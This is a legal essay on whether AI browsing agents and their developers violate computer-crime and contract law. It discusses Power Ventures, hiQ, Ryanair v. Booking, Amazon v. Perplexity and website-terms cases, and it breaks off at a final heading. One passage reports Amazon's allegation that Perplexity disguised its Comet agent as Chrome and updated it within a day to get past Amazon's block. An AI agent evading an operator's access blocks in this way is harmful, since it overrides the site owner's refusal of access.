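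In December of that year, Power offered $100 to the first 100 people who each brought in 100 new friends. If a user clicked a "Yes, I do!" button, Power created an event, photo or status on the user's Facebook profile, and in many cases messages went to the user's friends. Facebook's system sent more than 60,000 emails promoting Power. Facebook discovered the campaign on December 1 and sent a cease-and-desist letter that day. It also tried to get Power to join its program for outside developers, which had its own terms, but Power resisted. Facebook then blocked Power's network address, and Power switched to others. The campaign ended in late January 2009, after Facebook had sued.

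Judge Susan Graber's opinion for the panel, in the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), moves in five steps:

1. Access is without authorization if the visitor has no permission, or if someone has explicitly revoked it.
2. By clicking the button, Facebook's users arguably gave Power permission, much as a person might let a friend log on to an email account. Power's visits before the letter were therefore not unauthorized.
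3. Users control their own data and pages, while Facebook controls the servers that store them. Once Facebook objects, a visitor needs permission from both.
4. Facebook's letter revoked its permission, and Power understood this.
5. Power's visits after the letter were therefore without authorization, even though the users had agreed to them.

Power left stronger evidence for the fourth step than most developers will. It admitted during the lawsuit that it had used Facebook's data without permission after Facebook told it to stop. Soon after Facebook's letter arrived, Power's chief executive, Steven Vachani, wrote that the company should prepare for Facebook to block it and should turn the fight into "a national battle that gets us huge attention".

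Graber wrote that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, and Power apparently had no contract with Facebook to break. The letter mattered because it told Power specifically that it could no longer access the site. Getting around an IP address block does not violate the statute by itself either, since a blocked visitor may not notice the block or may think a roommate on the same connection caused it. In this case, the blocks were further evidence that Facebook had withdrawn permission.

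The judges threw out an award of more than $3 million and told the trial court to count only the harm done after the letter. They left Vachani personally liable because he had conceived and directed the campaign. Facebook met the $5,000 minimum for a private lawsuit by counting the time its employees spent investigating and responding to Power.

### The safe-deposit box

The argument depends on the third step, which Graber defended with an analogy. A man wants to borrow jewelry that a friend keeps in a safe-deposit box at a bank. The friend agrees and lends him the key, but he arrives carrying a shotgun, and the bank ejects and bans him. To go back, he needs the bank's consent to enter the building as well as the friend's consent to open the box.

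Seyfarth's *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016) objects that the analogy lacks nuance. The analogy relies heavily on the shotgun. Any bank would eject an armed man, and its customers would be glad, whereas Facebook objected to a promotional campaign by a company that would not sign its developer terms. The same judges had just held that Power's messages were not misleading under federal spam law. If the visitor were instead an unarmed courier, banned because the bank was starting its own courier service, readers might be less sure that he belonged in the same class as a burglar.

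A defender of the ruling can answer that the gun only makes the example vivid. Banks may exclude people for much weaker reasons, and the example is about who has the power to exclude. That answer works for a building, where the owner's control over entry is long established, but critics dispute whether a web server is enough like a building. When Power Ventures (2017) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, its petition cited Mark Lemley, a law professor who had criticized judges for treating the internet as a physical place. It also cited Orin Kerr, who had complained in the Washington Post that the ruling made it a federal crime to visit a website against its owner's wishes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

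*Van Buren* gave the critics a further argument. If only code can bar access, Facebook's letter did not bar Power, because the users' passwords still worked. In 2022 Berzon instead treated Power's access as barred, because Facebook required a password from everyone and had revoked Power's permission to use one. She distinguished hiQ because the data it collected was open to anyone with a browser. Together the two rulings give site operators an incentive to require accounts, even free ones, because a cease-and-desist letter can end a visitor's permission to access a page behind a login but probably has no effect under the CFAA if everyone can read the page.

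Sharing a password does not by itself determine whether someone has violated the CFAA. In *Durenleau*, the Third Circuit case about two employees who broke company computer policies, one of the women was at home sick without remote access and gave the other her login. The colleague signed in, found a spreadsheet of company passwords and emailed it to her, as Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025) describes. The Third Circuit found no CFAA violation. The Ninth Circuit did find one in a second ruling on David Nosal, the former recruiter, where a former employee had used current employees' logins. The cases are easier to reconcile if liability depends on whether the computer's owner had refused access to the person using it. The owner had barred the former employee, and Facebook had barred Power, while both women in *Durenleau* still worked for the company whose system they used.

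### When the user has said yes

*Meta v. BrandTotal* involved user permission in a form closer to today's agents. BrandTotal, an advertising analytics company, paid volunteers to install a browser extension that reported the advertisements they saw on Facebook. The volunteers had consented, but Meta sued under its terms of service as well as the CFAA, and a volunteer's consent cannot release a company from its own promise to Meta. In June 2022 the trial court stated that a plaintiff can win a contract judgment with nominal damages, a token sum, even if it suffered no appreciable harm. Judge Chen relied on that passage against hiQ a few months later. Users' consent is therefore no defense to a contract claim against a developer that has accepted a site's terms, though the resulting judgment may be small.

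In *Ryanair v. Booking*, the airline objected to Booking.com acting as a middleman for travelers buying its tickets. Ryanair sent Booking.com cease-and-desist letters and sued it in Delaware in September 2020. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com* (2025), the airline argued that Booking.com had no authorization to use any part of Ryanair's website. Ryanair alleged that partner companies such as Etraveli, which supplied flights to Booking.com, made some of the visits to the site. The court had let the case proceed on the theory that a company can be liable under the CFAA if it directs, encourages or induces someone else's unauthorized access (District of Delaware, 2025). A developer might face a claim under the same theory if it sends its users' agents to a site whose operator has refused them access.

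In the summer of 2024, a jury unanimously found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA and put Ryanair's loss at exactly $5,000, the minimum for a lawsuit. In *Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*, McCarthy thought it very unlikely that real technical losses would equal that amount. *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping* (McCarthy, 2025) blames a confusing instruction from the judge. On January 22, 2025, the judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved losses of $5,000.

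The reversal therefore leaves open whether a customer's wishes can substitute for the airline's permission. It does show how hard the loss requirement can be to meet, even for a large company with years to collect evidence. The case went to the Third Circuit, where the Reporters Committee filed a brief in July 2025 warning of the consequences for data journalists. Booking.com is among the travel agents that have since agreed to Ryanair's transparency standards, according to *Ryanair wins jurisdictional case against Edreams in High Court* (Corry, 2026), but it is unclear what that agreement means for the American appeal.

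### The Chinese rule of layered consent

Chinese courts considered a related question under unfair competition law. Sina Weibo is a microblogging platform, and Maimai is a professional networking app that once let people sign in with their Weibo accounts. Maimai gathered job and education details about Weibo users, including people who had never joined Maimai. In December 2016 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Sina, holding that an outside company needs three consents to take user data through a platform's official interface and use it: the user must allow the platform to share the data, the platform must allow the company to take it, and the user must separately allow the company to use it.

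This resembles Graber's bank, except that the Maimai rule requires the outside company to get the platform's consent before it begins, whereas under *Power Ventures* the user's permission was arguably enough until Facebook objected. If a court applied the rule to a browsing agent, the developer could not treat a shop's silence as permission. That would extend the rule, since Maimai used a data interface that Sina offered to developers under a contract, while a browsing agent uses the same pages as a human customer.

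### The coffee filter under both precedents

The agent in Case 1 compares prices on public pages, so *hiQ* is the nearest precedent. Under its reasoning, the visit is probably not access without authorization, and a cease-and-desist letter probably wouldn't change that, because hiQ had received one. The contract question depends on whether anyone involved has accepted the shop's terms. The user has not, but the developer may have done so without thinking about agents, as hiQ accepted LinkedIn's agreement when it bought advertising. A developer that advertises on a marketplace should perhaps check the terms it accepted.

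Case 2 resembles the period before Facebook's letter. The user has let the agent into the account, the site operator has not told this developer to stay out, and the ban on agents in the terms does not by itself make the visit unauthorized. The user may still be in breach of contract. A shop could try to make such visits unauthorized by stating in its terms that a customer's permission ends automatically when an agent enters the account. Graber noticed that her two rules would conflict in that situation, since the clause would revoke permission but only through the terms, and she left the problem for another case.

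On its face, Case 3 resembles *Power Ventures*, because the site operator has written to the developer and the developer continues with the user's permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that precedent when she granted Amazon's injunction in March 2026. According to Ropes & Gray, the Ninth Circuit distinguished *Power Ventures* in August as a case about a company that had directly caused messages to go out. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judges did not overrule it, so a developer that itself enters accounts after receiving a letter remains at risk.

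The user in Case 3 is in a stronger position. The letter revokes the developer's permission, and the user is like the friend in Graber's analogy, who owns the jewelry and was never banned from the bank. The pop-up Amazon showed Muse users comes closer to a personal notice, because it reached customers during the visit. But Amazon was objecting to the agent, and customers were still free to come back and shop for themselves.

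## Who visits the site, the user or the agent's maker: Amazon v. Perplexity

In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit assumed that Power had entered Facebook's computers and asked only whether it had permission. That assumption is harder to make about a browsing agent, because the user sets the task, the developer's model chooses each click, and a browser on the user's or the developer's machine sends the request to the shop. A cease-and-desist letter to the developer can shut it out of its users' shopping accounts only if the developer is the visitor. On August 4, 2026, in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit held that the visitor was probably the user.

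### From Buy with Pro to the lawsuit

The two companies first clashed over a product that worked differently from Comet, Perplexity's browser. In November 2024, Perplexity was offering subscribers a feature called Buy with Pro, which placed their Amazon orders through a few accounts that Perplexity ran itself, so it was clearly Perplexity that was accessing the store. Kaba, Amazon's lawyer, wrote that this broke the terms of Amazon Prime and could make it hard for customers to return goods. By his account, Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled on terms.

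Perplexity launched Comet on July 9, 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which summarizes Amazon's complaint. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and its optional agent, the Assistant, shops through the user's Amazon account. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. On August 4, Amazon complained to another Perplexity executive, who by Amazon's account replied that Comet was not "agentic".

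Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. The Assistant's requests carried the same string as Google Chrome's, so Amazon's engineers had to search network traffic for other traces of the Assistant. They blocked it on August 19, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after the block. Amazon raised the matter with Srinivas twice in September, and on October 2 Perplexity made Comet free for everyone. Kaba's letter of October 31 set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Monday, November 3, and Amazon sued the next day.

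Perplexity responded with a blog post called "Bullying is Not Innovation", in which it accused Amazon of wanting to sell more advertisements. Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025. In its complaint, Amazon objects that it has to filter the agent's ad views out of its advertisers' bills.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, quotes Amazon's two claims under the CFAA. The first, under section 1030(a)(2), was that Perplexity had obtained customers' private information through unauthorized access. The second, under section 1030(a)(4), was that Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers with intent to defraud, because it presented the Assistant's requests as coming from logged-in customers. Amazon also sued under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It cited its Conditions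 of Use as evidence but did not at first sue for breach of them. It put its losses at well over $260,000.

Amazon's lawyers may have foreseen the problem that later defeated the injunction. They asked for an order that would have stopped Perplexity from entering the store with AI agents and from "providing a means for others" to do so.

### Judge Chesney's injunction

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, though she had indicated in her tentative ruling that the question was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity, through Comet, entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". That finding applies the two-consent rule from *Power Ventures*. She counted the hours Amazon's employees had spent detecting and blocking Comet toward the $5,000 minimum loss. She also found that Amazon would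 suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, because Perplexity would continue its conduct.

The short order treated Perplexity as the visitor without much argument. Kieran McCarthy, writing on Eric Goldman's blog, called it "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents.

Schwarz, in *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, found a different weakness in Amazon's claim. In its letter, Facebook had told Power to stay out, while Amazon told Perplexity in its letter to stop disguising its agent and to follow the Conditions of Use. Schwarz reads this as conditional permission. Breaking the condition would be a breach of terms, which *Van Buren* seems to place outside the CFAA. This argument fits the letter better than the whole history, because Amazon says in its complaint that it told Perplexity in August that it could not deploy the Comet agent in the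 store at all. The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on access, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon had revoked its permission.

Chesney delayed her order for a week, and Perplexity appealed the next day. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that two Ninth Circuit judges, Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay, then suspended the order. The suspension would last through the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so Comet apparently never had to stop operating on Amazon.

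### How a click reaches Amazon

In its appeal brief, Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to stifle rivals to its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Trade groups for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs. At the June 11 hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a law much older than the technology (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

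The judges took their description of the technology from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also signed. When the user asks Comet for the coffee filter, the browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, and the user's browser makes the next request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers influence what the browser requests, but they never contact Amazon.

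### A tool and the person who uses it

Judge Milan Smith, writing for the three-judge panel, started from the definition of access in *Van Buren*, which is entering a computer system or a part of it (Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*). Perplexity's servers did not communicate with Amazon's, so Perplexity could have entered them only through the Assistant.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and Smith read "whoever" to mean a person. The Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, so it cannot be the visitor. This helps Perplexity less than some summaries suggest, because the definition of "whoever" that Smith cited, from the federal code's chapter on firearms, includes companies. Perplexity could therefore still be the person who used the tool.

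The result depends on Smith's conclusion that the user, not Perplexity, uses the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. In his view, Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but those activities "by themselves" are not entry. He gave few reasons for drawing the line there. Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide what to buy.

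Neither side relied on a precedent that fit the case well. Perplexity cited *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a trial court found that a browser extension did not access Facebook's servers when it copied advertisements already sent to a volunteer's computer. Smith accepted that the Assistant does more than copy. Amazon cited *Power Ventures*, but Smith answered that the judges in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

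Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly. Berzon had followed the same principle in *hiQ*, a civil case. Even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, he thought it too far from the statute's purpose of stopping hackers. Under that reading, Amazon customers who switched on the Assistant might also be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting Perplexity's unlawful access.

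The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, raised a related concern about research. The institute's summary of the brief explains that many tools for studying online platforms depend on volunteers who give the software access to their accounts. If the maker of such a tool counts as the visitor, it needs permission from both the platform and the volunteer, and platforms will seldom welcome the study.

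### The case for Amazon

At the hearing, which Educated Guesswork transcribes in part, Amazon's lawyer argued that if the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer is cut while the agent is shopping, the shopping stops. The lawyer said it should continue if the user alone were visiting Amazon.

Educated Guesswork replies that the connection is only a design choice. Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the user's computer, and the agent could then keep shopping without it. Amazon would probably object just as much. This is a good reply, but it also weakens the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. If it does not matter where the model runs, it is unclear why it should matter so much that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

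Comparisons support either answer. Someone who talks a friend through a website over the phone has not visited the site. A surgeon who operates a robot from another city has operated on the patient, although only the robot touched him. The Assistant falls between these cases because the user chooses the task and can cancel it, while Perplexity's model chooses the clicks, which the browser carries out automatically.

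Amazon's lawyer argued that the user was not the only visitor, which did not require showing that the user was absent. Two people can enter a building together, and the court in *Power Ventures* had treated Power as the visitor even though Facebook's users had started the campaign by clicking a button. Smith wrote as if there had to be exactly one visitor and did not explain why. The rule of lenity offers a partial answer, since the statute does not define how much remote control counts as entry. I think that doubt is real, but the ruling then rests more on caution about criminal law than on an account of what access is.

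Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and on September 10, 2026, the court refused.

### California's broader statute

Amazon had a better argument under the CDAFA. The California statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes [it] to be accessed". It also defines access more broadly, so causing input to a computer's logical or memory functions can be enough. Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant's clicks, which send input to Amazon's computers. On an ordinary reading, Perplexity looks like at least one cause of that input.

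Smith conceded that Amazon might be right about the broader definition, but he held that the statute still requires identifying the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. His reasoning addresses "accesses" but does little to resolve "causes", since an event can have more than one cause. California's state courts have final authority over the statute's meaning and might well read the words differently.

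### Harm to Amazon, and the limits of the ruling

The panel also rejected Chesney's findings on harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option and so damage customers' goodwill. Smith contrasted this with an earlier case in which customs officers had held up goods already promised to new customers, who would plainly have blamed the seller. A Comet user who gets a poor deal has chosen to shop through Comet and might blame Perplexity instead.

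Amazon's evidence on security was also weak. Only one of the attacks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Perplexity said the expert had not fully reproduced the risks and that the company had since dealt with them. Because the panel saw no likely violation to prevent, it thought an injunction would needlessly burden Perplexity and restrict consumers' choice.

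Smith's ruling is a prediction of who will win, based on the evidence so far. He confined it to access under the two computer crime statutes and to the technology the parties had described. He did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, or whether, on other facts, it might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity would be the visitor. The case has gone back to the trial court, where Amazon has amended its complaint.

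Amazon's fraud claim was not part of the appeal, but the ruling weakens it because that claim also requires access by Perplexity. Amazon also alleged that the Assistant's requests falsely appeared to come from logged-in customers, but if the customer is the one visiting, that appearance was largely accurate.

### When the browser runs in the cloud

Muse and OpenAI's cloud browser contact shops directly from machines their developers run, so the Perplexity ruling may not protect those developers. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, likewise predicts more risk for agents that do not connect through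 the customer's computer.

This is sound advice, though it makes liability depend on where the agent runs, which has little to do with Amazon's complaints. An agent in the cloud can compare the same prices, skip the same advertisements and buy the same filter as one on a laptop.

A developer could cite a copyright case to argue that the user is the visitor. Cablevision, a cable company, offered a video recorder that kept customers' recordings on the company's equipment instead of in a box under the television. A court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. By the same logic, the user of a cloud browser is the one visiting the site, even though Meta owns the machine. Eric Goldman, a law professor who uses the case to teach students how hard it is to say who acts online, writes on his blog that the Perplexity ruling reminded him of it.

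The comparison is closest when the user gives a precise order. A Cablevision customer chose the program to record, but a Muse user who asks for a coffee filter under $30 may leave the choice of shop, product and page to the model, which is less like pressing a record button. A court would also have to decide whether a rule about making copies applies to a statute about entering computers. After *Amazon v. Perplexity*, developers of cloud agents can therefore still argue that the user is the one visiting the site, though they have no ruling in their favor.

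### When the developer helps its users get in

*Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 dispute over software for buying scarce concert tickets, is awkward for Perplexity. As Goldman interprets the facts, which he calls murky, RMG gave its software to ticket brokers, who ran it to get tickets to Hannah Montana concerts. RMG kept helping them, for instance by routing their requests through many network addresses so Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

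If the person who runs the software is always the only one responsible, Ticketmaster should have sued the brokers. Goldman sees two possible solutions. Amazon might have a good claim against Perplexity under some other law, or a software maker might become the visitor once it does enough to help its users. He dislikes the second possibility because nobody knows how much help is enough, and companies would have to pay for long lawsuits to find out.

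The line could be drawn at RMG's relaying of requests. The relayed requests reached Ticketmaster from RMG's addresses, whereas Comet's requests come straight from the user's machine. But the August 2025 update to Comet looks more like RMG's conduct. If Amazon's account is right, Perplexity saw that its users' agent could no longer get in, and Perplexity, not any user, decided to change the product to restore access. The Ninth Circuit mentioned the dispute about the update only in a footnote, and a fuller record of it may be Amazon's best chance of showing the kind of control that the panel left open.

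### When nobody asked for the visit

The panel's view of the Assistant also depends on the user directing it. Smith noted that the Assistant cannot work wholly independently because it needs the user's request as well as Perplexity's instructions. Some agents need much less direction. An agent that searches for apartments for weeks may visit hundreds of pages based on a one-sentence request. It is probably still acting for the user, much as a recorder set to record a weekly program is still following its owner's order.

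A harder case is an agent that notices from old receipts that the coffee filter is due for replacement and orders one unasked. The CFAA requires intentional access, but the user has not thought about a filter, let alone a particular shop. Under the panel's reasoning, the agent cannot be the visitor either. A court would then have to treat the developer as the visitor, stretch the user's general consent to cover the visit, or conclude that no one had accessed the site in the way the statute describes. The last result would be odd, since site operators would lose protection as agents became more independent. It would also be hard to prove that a developer intended to visit a particular shop when it had only built an agent that might go there.

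Educated Guesswork describes a still clearer case. Without using the model, a developer could send its own commands to the browsers on its users' computers to collect pages that no user had requested. The requests would come from users' machines and perhaps carry their logins, but most engineers, and probably most judges, would say that the developer was visiting those sites. Nobody has accused Perplexity of this. The example shows that the address a request comes from is not enough to determine who visited a site, and that a court must also ask whose purpose the visit served.

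### Where the ruling leaves the user

Smith worried that Amazon's theory could turn customers into accomplices. But under his own theory, the customers are the visitors, so they would be the main defendants if a visit were unauthorized. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring its computer crime claims against Perplexity's users.

Most users have a good defense. They have an account and a working password, and under *Van Buren*, breaking a rule about how to use an account probably does not make the access unauthorized. Amazon would also struggle to trace a $5,000 loss to one customer. The Justice Department's policy against prosecuting people for breaching a website's terms gives users some protection too.

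The position changes if Amazon deals with the user directly. Under *Power Ventures*, a site operator can withdraw a particular visitor's permission with a letter. If Amazon closes an account because its owner used an agent, and the owner tells the agent to open a new account and keep using the site, the owner knows that Amazon has withdrawn permission and cannot say that only Perplexity accessed the site. The example is plausible because, according to Schwarz, Amazon briefly suspended some customers' accounts during the dispute before changing course.

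In that situation, the developer might still be liable for encouraging a banned customer to return. The trial court in *Ryanair v. Booking* allowed a similar claim, that one company had induced another's unauthorized access. Schwarz reports that the companies settled in August 2025, so no appeals court tested the theory in that case.

For ordinary users, a breach of contract claim is the more immediate risk, since a footnote in Smith's opinion preserves Amazon's "private terms of service for its users". Schwarz points out that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to people who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". That describes a Comet user exactly, but it is less clear that it covers a developer that never agreed to the conditions.

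Amazon has obvious reasons not to sue its own customers individually, and Educated Guesswork suspects that this is why site operators prefer to pursue the software's maker. The blog objects that the same approach would let a website forbid ad blockers in its terms and then sue any company whose browser included one. Goldman gives the site operators' side more weight. Amazon clearly said it did not want these visits, and operators need some power to turn visitors away to fend off attacks. But he also expects operators to claim more power than they need, and if many sites had enforceable bans, people would have to check for permission before opening a page.

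## Who has accepted the terms when an agent does the browsing

Cooley warns developers that contract claims survive the Perplexity ruling. Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21, 2026, a day after Amazon's pop-up for Muse users appeared. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both moves as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. But a breach claim requires a contract, which cannot form without assent.

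### Notice and an outward act

Assent depends on a person's conduct, whatever they privately thought of the terms. Under the California law test set out in the Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the person must have had notice of the terms, meaning that they knew of them or that a reasonable person in their position would have. They must also have done something, such as clicking a button, that they had reason to know the other side would take as agreement.

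Websites seek assent to their terms in several ways. With browsewrap, a company posts its terms behind a link and claims that anyone who uses the site accepts them. With sign-in wrap, a notice near a sign-up or purchase button states that pressing the button means accepting the terms. Clickwrap requires the visitor to click a button or tick a box that says "I agree". Scrollwrap, a stricter version, requires the visitor to scroll through the whole text first. Courts usually enforce clickwrap and scrollwrap and usually refuse to enforce browsewrap, so much of the litigation concerns sign-in wrap. The National Law Review's *From Click to Contract* (2026) finds the same test of notice and assent in recent rulings from four federal courts of appeals.

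Few of the cases about whether someone accepted a website's terms involve robots. Typically, a customer sues and the company points to a clause in its terms that sends disputes to a private arbitrator. But a customer who accepted that clause also accepted the ban on robots in the same terms, so the rulings on acceptance apply to both.

### A link that nobody follows

The leading early case on browsewrap is *Specht v. Netscape*, which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2002. Users had downloaded a free Netscape program by clicking a button, and they could see the license terms only if they scrolled below it. The court held that the users had not agreed to the arbitration clause in those terms, because they had no reason to scroll down and nothing showed that they had seen the terms.

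In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the link to the terms was easier to find. It appeared on every page, including near the checkout button. Kevin Nguyen ordered two discounted tablets on the website, and Barnes & Noble canceled the order the next day. The Ninth Circuit held that the terms did not bind him, because a visible link is not enough if the site gives no other notice and asks for no act of agreement. Barnes & Noble also argued that Nguyen should have known about the terms because his own website had similar ones. The court considered that irrelevant, since site operators are responsible for telling visitors what they are agreeing to.

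### The words beside the button

The Ninth Circuit set out its current approach to sign-in wrap in *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022). Two women had given their phone numbers to websites that offered rewards such as gift cards, and then received unwanted marketing messages. The websites had placed a sentence in tiny gray type above a large "Continue" button, stating that the visitor understood and agreed to the terms. A site operator has to make such a notice easy to see and explain that pressing the button counts as agreement, and these websites did neither.

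Three years later, in *Chabolla*, the court applied this test strictly. Katherine Chabolla had bought a $39 trial subscription from ClassPass, which sells access to gyms. She passed through three screens, each with a small gray notice and a blue link to the terms. On the first screen, the notice was below a "Sign up with Facebook" button that she had no reason to use. The second screen's notice referred to "signing up", but its button was labeled "Continue". On the third, the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" appeared above a button labeled "Redeem now", but the screen didn't explain that clicking the button meant agreeing.

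The Ninth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that she had not accepted the terms. Judge Salvador Mendoza wrote that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". Judge Jay Bybee, dissenting, thought that someone who had clicked past three notices and typed in a credit card number plainly knew she was entering a contract with terms. Bybee is probably right about what people understand, but Mendoza's rule is easy for companies to follow, because one clear sentence naming the button would have solved the problem.

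In *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, a later lawsuit over credits that customers could not redeem, a district court found ClassPass's terms binding despite *Chabolla*. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, discusses the case.

The type of purchase also matters. People who open an account expect a continuing relationship with rules, so they have more reason to look for small print than people who make a single purchase. A shopper who buys one coffee filter as a guest therefore has a better argument than one who registers first that a faint notice is not binding.

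### Clicking without reading

Clickwrap leaves much less room for dispute. In February 2026, a federal court in Indiana enforced a clickwrap agreement in *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot*, Proskauer reports. A man who had fallen for a cryptocurrency scam had accepted the terms on a bitcoin ATM's screen before sending the money, and the judge ordered him to arbitrate.

None of these tests depends on whether the person read the terms, and almost nobody does. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those left too soon to have read more than a small part. This casts doubt on the theory the paper was testing, that a minority of careful readers keeps terms fair for everyone because sellers don't want to lose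 them.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms would have taken about 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The researchers had planted clauses that allowed members' data to go to the National Security Agency and required members to give up their first-born child as payment. About 98 percent of the students missed them. Students in an experiment may be more careless than shoppers with money at stake, though the software study shows little sign of this.

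The law can bind users to terms they haven't read, because exempting them would reward people for not reading. Not having read the terms is therefore no defense if the notice was clear and the user clicked to accept. A browsing agent can read a long agreement in seconds, which makes ignorance easier to avoid, but whether that creates a moral duty to read is a separate question.

### The apple stand

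Someone can accept a website's terms without clicking anything, by knowing the terms and taking what the site offers. The main authority is the Second Circuit's *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004), which involved a software robot.

Register.com sold website addresses, known as domain names. Its agreement with ICANN, the nonprofit that administers the domain name system, required it to let the public look up who had registered each name. Verio, which sold website services, built a robot that sent many queries a day to collect the contact details of Register.com's new customers. Verio used the details to market its services to them. Each reply from Register.com came with a notice that, by submitting a query, the visitor had agreed not to use the data for mass marketing by email. Register.com later extended the notice to post and telephone. Verio stopped the emails but refused to stop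 marketing by post and telephone, and Register.com sued in August 2000.

Verio argued that it had not agreed to the terms because the notice appeared only after each query, when the data had already been delivered. Judge Pierre Leval responded with an analogy. A visitor to a roadside fruit stand bites into an apple and only on the way out sees a sign giving the price as 50 cents. He may well owe nothing for that apple. But suppose he returns several times a day and takes more apples without paying, arguing that he always sees the sign after the first bite. He already knows the price by then, so he accepts it when he takes the apple.

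Leval conceded that Verio's argument would have had considerable force if Verio had sent only a few queries. But its robot came back every day, and Verio admitted that it knew the terms. Verio also argued that it had rejected the terms and had never clicked "I agree". Leval replied that a visitor who knows the terms can either accept them or go without the data. He distinguished *Specht* because Netscape's users had visited once and might never have seen the terms.

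The court upheld a preliminary injunction, so it found only that Register.com was likely to win its contract claim. One of the three judges, Fred Parker, began drafting an opinion for Register.com but changed his mind and concluded that there might be no contract. He died before the decision, and his colleagues printed his draft as an appendix.

The comparison is weak because the owner of the stand owns the apples and may charge what he likes, while Register.com had promised ICANN to let people use the data for any lawful purpose except a few such as mass email. Its ban on marketing by post and telephone broke that agreement. The Second Circuit held that only ICANN could enforce the promise, and ICANN sided with Register.com on that question. The holding works as contract law, but Verio's use of the data seems less like stealing apples once the promise is taken into account.

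In *Southwest Airlines v. BoardFirst* (2007), a Texas federal court extended the reasoning to a company that acted for customers. For a small fee, BoardFirst checked travelers in on Southwest's website to get them an early place in the boarding line. The site's terms, posted behind a link, prohibited commercial use. BoardFirst knew this at least from the time Southwest wrote to complain, and the court held that it accepted the terms by continuing to use the site. As in *BrandTotal*, the customers' consent was no defense.

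How the apple stand analogy from Verio applies to browsing agents depends on whether the user or the developer is treated as taking the apple. A user who sends an agent to an online shop once, without knowing its terms, is like a visitor taking a first apple before seeing the price. The developer's agents may visit the same shop thousands of times a day, and after a cease-and-desist letter the developer knows the terms. The comparison with Verio is fairly close for a cloud agent such as Muse, which reaches the shop from Meta's own machines. A developer like Perplexity can cite the Ninth Circuit's finding that the user is the visitor to argue that the developer takes nothing from the shop. But that finding concerned computer crime statutes, and a court could decide that Perplexity also takes a benefit from the visit when its servers receive the page.

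### When software makes the contract

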